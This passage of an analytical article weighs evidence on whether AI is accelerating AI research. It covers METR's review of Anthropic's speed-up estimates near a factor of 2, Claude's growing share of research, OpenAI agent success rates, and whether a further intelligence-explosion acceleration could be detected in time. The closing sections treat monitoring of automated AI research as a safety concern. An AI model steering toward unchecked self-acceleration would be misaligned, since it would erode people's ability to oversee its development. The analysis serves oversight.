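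The data don't show which of these positions is right. The statistical interval runs from well below 2 to well above it, and the choice of baseline matters even more. Anthropic's rule refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, so a company that had been improving unusually slowly should compare itself with a faster period. Cotra may well be right about the wording of the policy, but the public evidence supports nothing stronger than "near the threshold".

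Anthropic's handling of its earlier estimates gives reason for concern. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

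"Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with a central estimate of just under 2, but readers would have imagined a lower figure. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, in a passage quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

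McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands in relation to the policy. The analysis would be most useful if it included the growth of computing power for experiments and the evidence behind the 80% estimate, because most of the disagreement is about those two numbers.

### What other measures add

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". It reported in September that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

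Even if the ratings are accurate, a 26% share could on its own make research at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to speed up the 74% that people lead. This fits what METR heard in its interviews, that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

OpenAI measures how often its agents finish real research tasks without help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

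| Length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research. Its staff do value the agents. The typical researcher said it would be worth giving up 30% of the team's computing power to keep them for three months. But this measures how useful people believe the agents are, so it has some of the same problems as Anthropic's polls.

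The writer Ramez Naam interprets the company data very differently. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's time horizon chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and he argues that the gap is widening.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of success rate. If we fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, the length of task that agents complete half the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to over two hours in October, doubling every five months. But the length they complete 80% of the time rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are very rough because they require extending the curve far below two hours, but they are close to Naam's own result.

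Agents therefore seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. Naam is right that this is a long way from an AI system that a company can leave unsupervised. Unreliability is less of a problem when AI assists a researcher, who can start ten attempts and keep the one that works, as long as checking an attempt takes less time than making one. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that full automation is near, but they don't contradict METR's claim about assisted research.

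A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, examined the part of research that is hardest to score. AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, since agents that produced acceptable research half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. But the study supports the suspicion that progress on easily checked tasks, which Anthropic's index measures, exaggerates progress on research that requires judgement.

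### Has the pace risen once, or is it still rising?

All this evidence concerns a single, roughly twofold increase in pace. On Anthropic's index, that would be a straight line that becomes steeper once. A better tool could produce this result by raising k in the growth equation but not r. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to rise again as the better models take over more of the research.

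Cotra thinks it could, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR is more cautious but sees a significant risk of further acceleration. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in capability adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries, and one doubling of the pace isn't enough to show that. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

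METR's interval indicates roughly how long it would take to detect another increase. With one year of scores after October 2025, METR could measure the change in pace to within a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. If most of this uncertainty comes from that single year, comparing it with the following year would be accurate to within a factor of about 1.55. Measured growth would then have to rise from 29 points a year to about 45 for METR to detect an increase. For an 80% chance of detection, the true rate would have to reach about 55 points a year, nearly double today's.

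Repeating the assessment in October 2027 would therefore probably detect a second doubling but could easily miss a 30% increase. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the uncertainty from modelling choices, which moved METR's first estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. The index would also need enough hard tasks to measure the new models, and METR would need to know how quickly Anthropic's research computing had grown. If the pace doubled again while computing power stayed on its old trend, neither a late start in reinforcement learning nor a larger supply of chips would explain it well.
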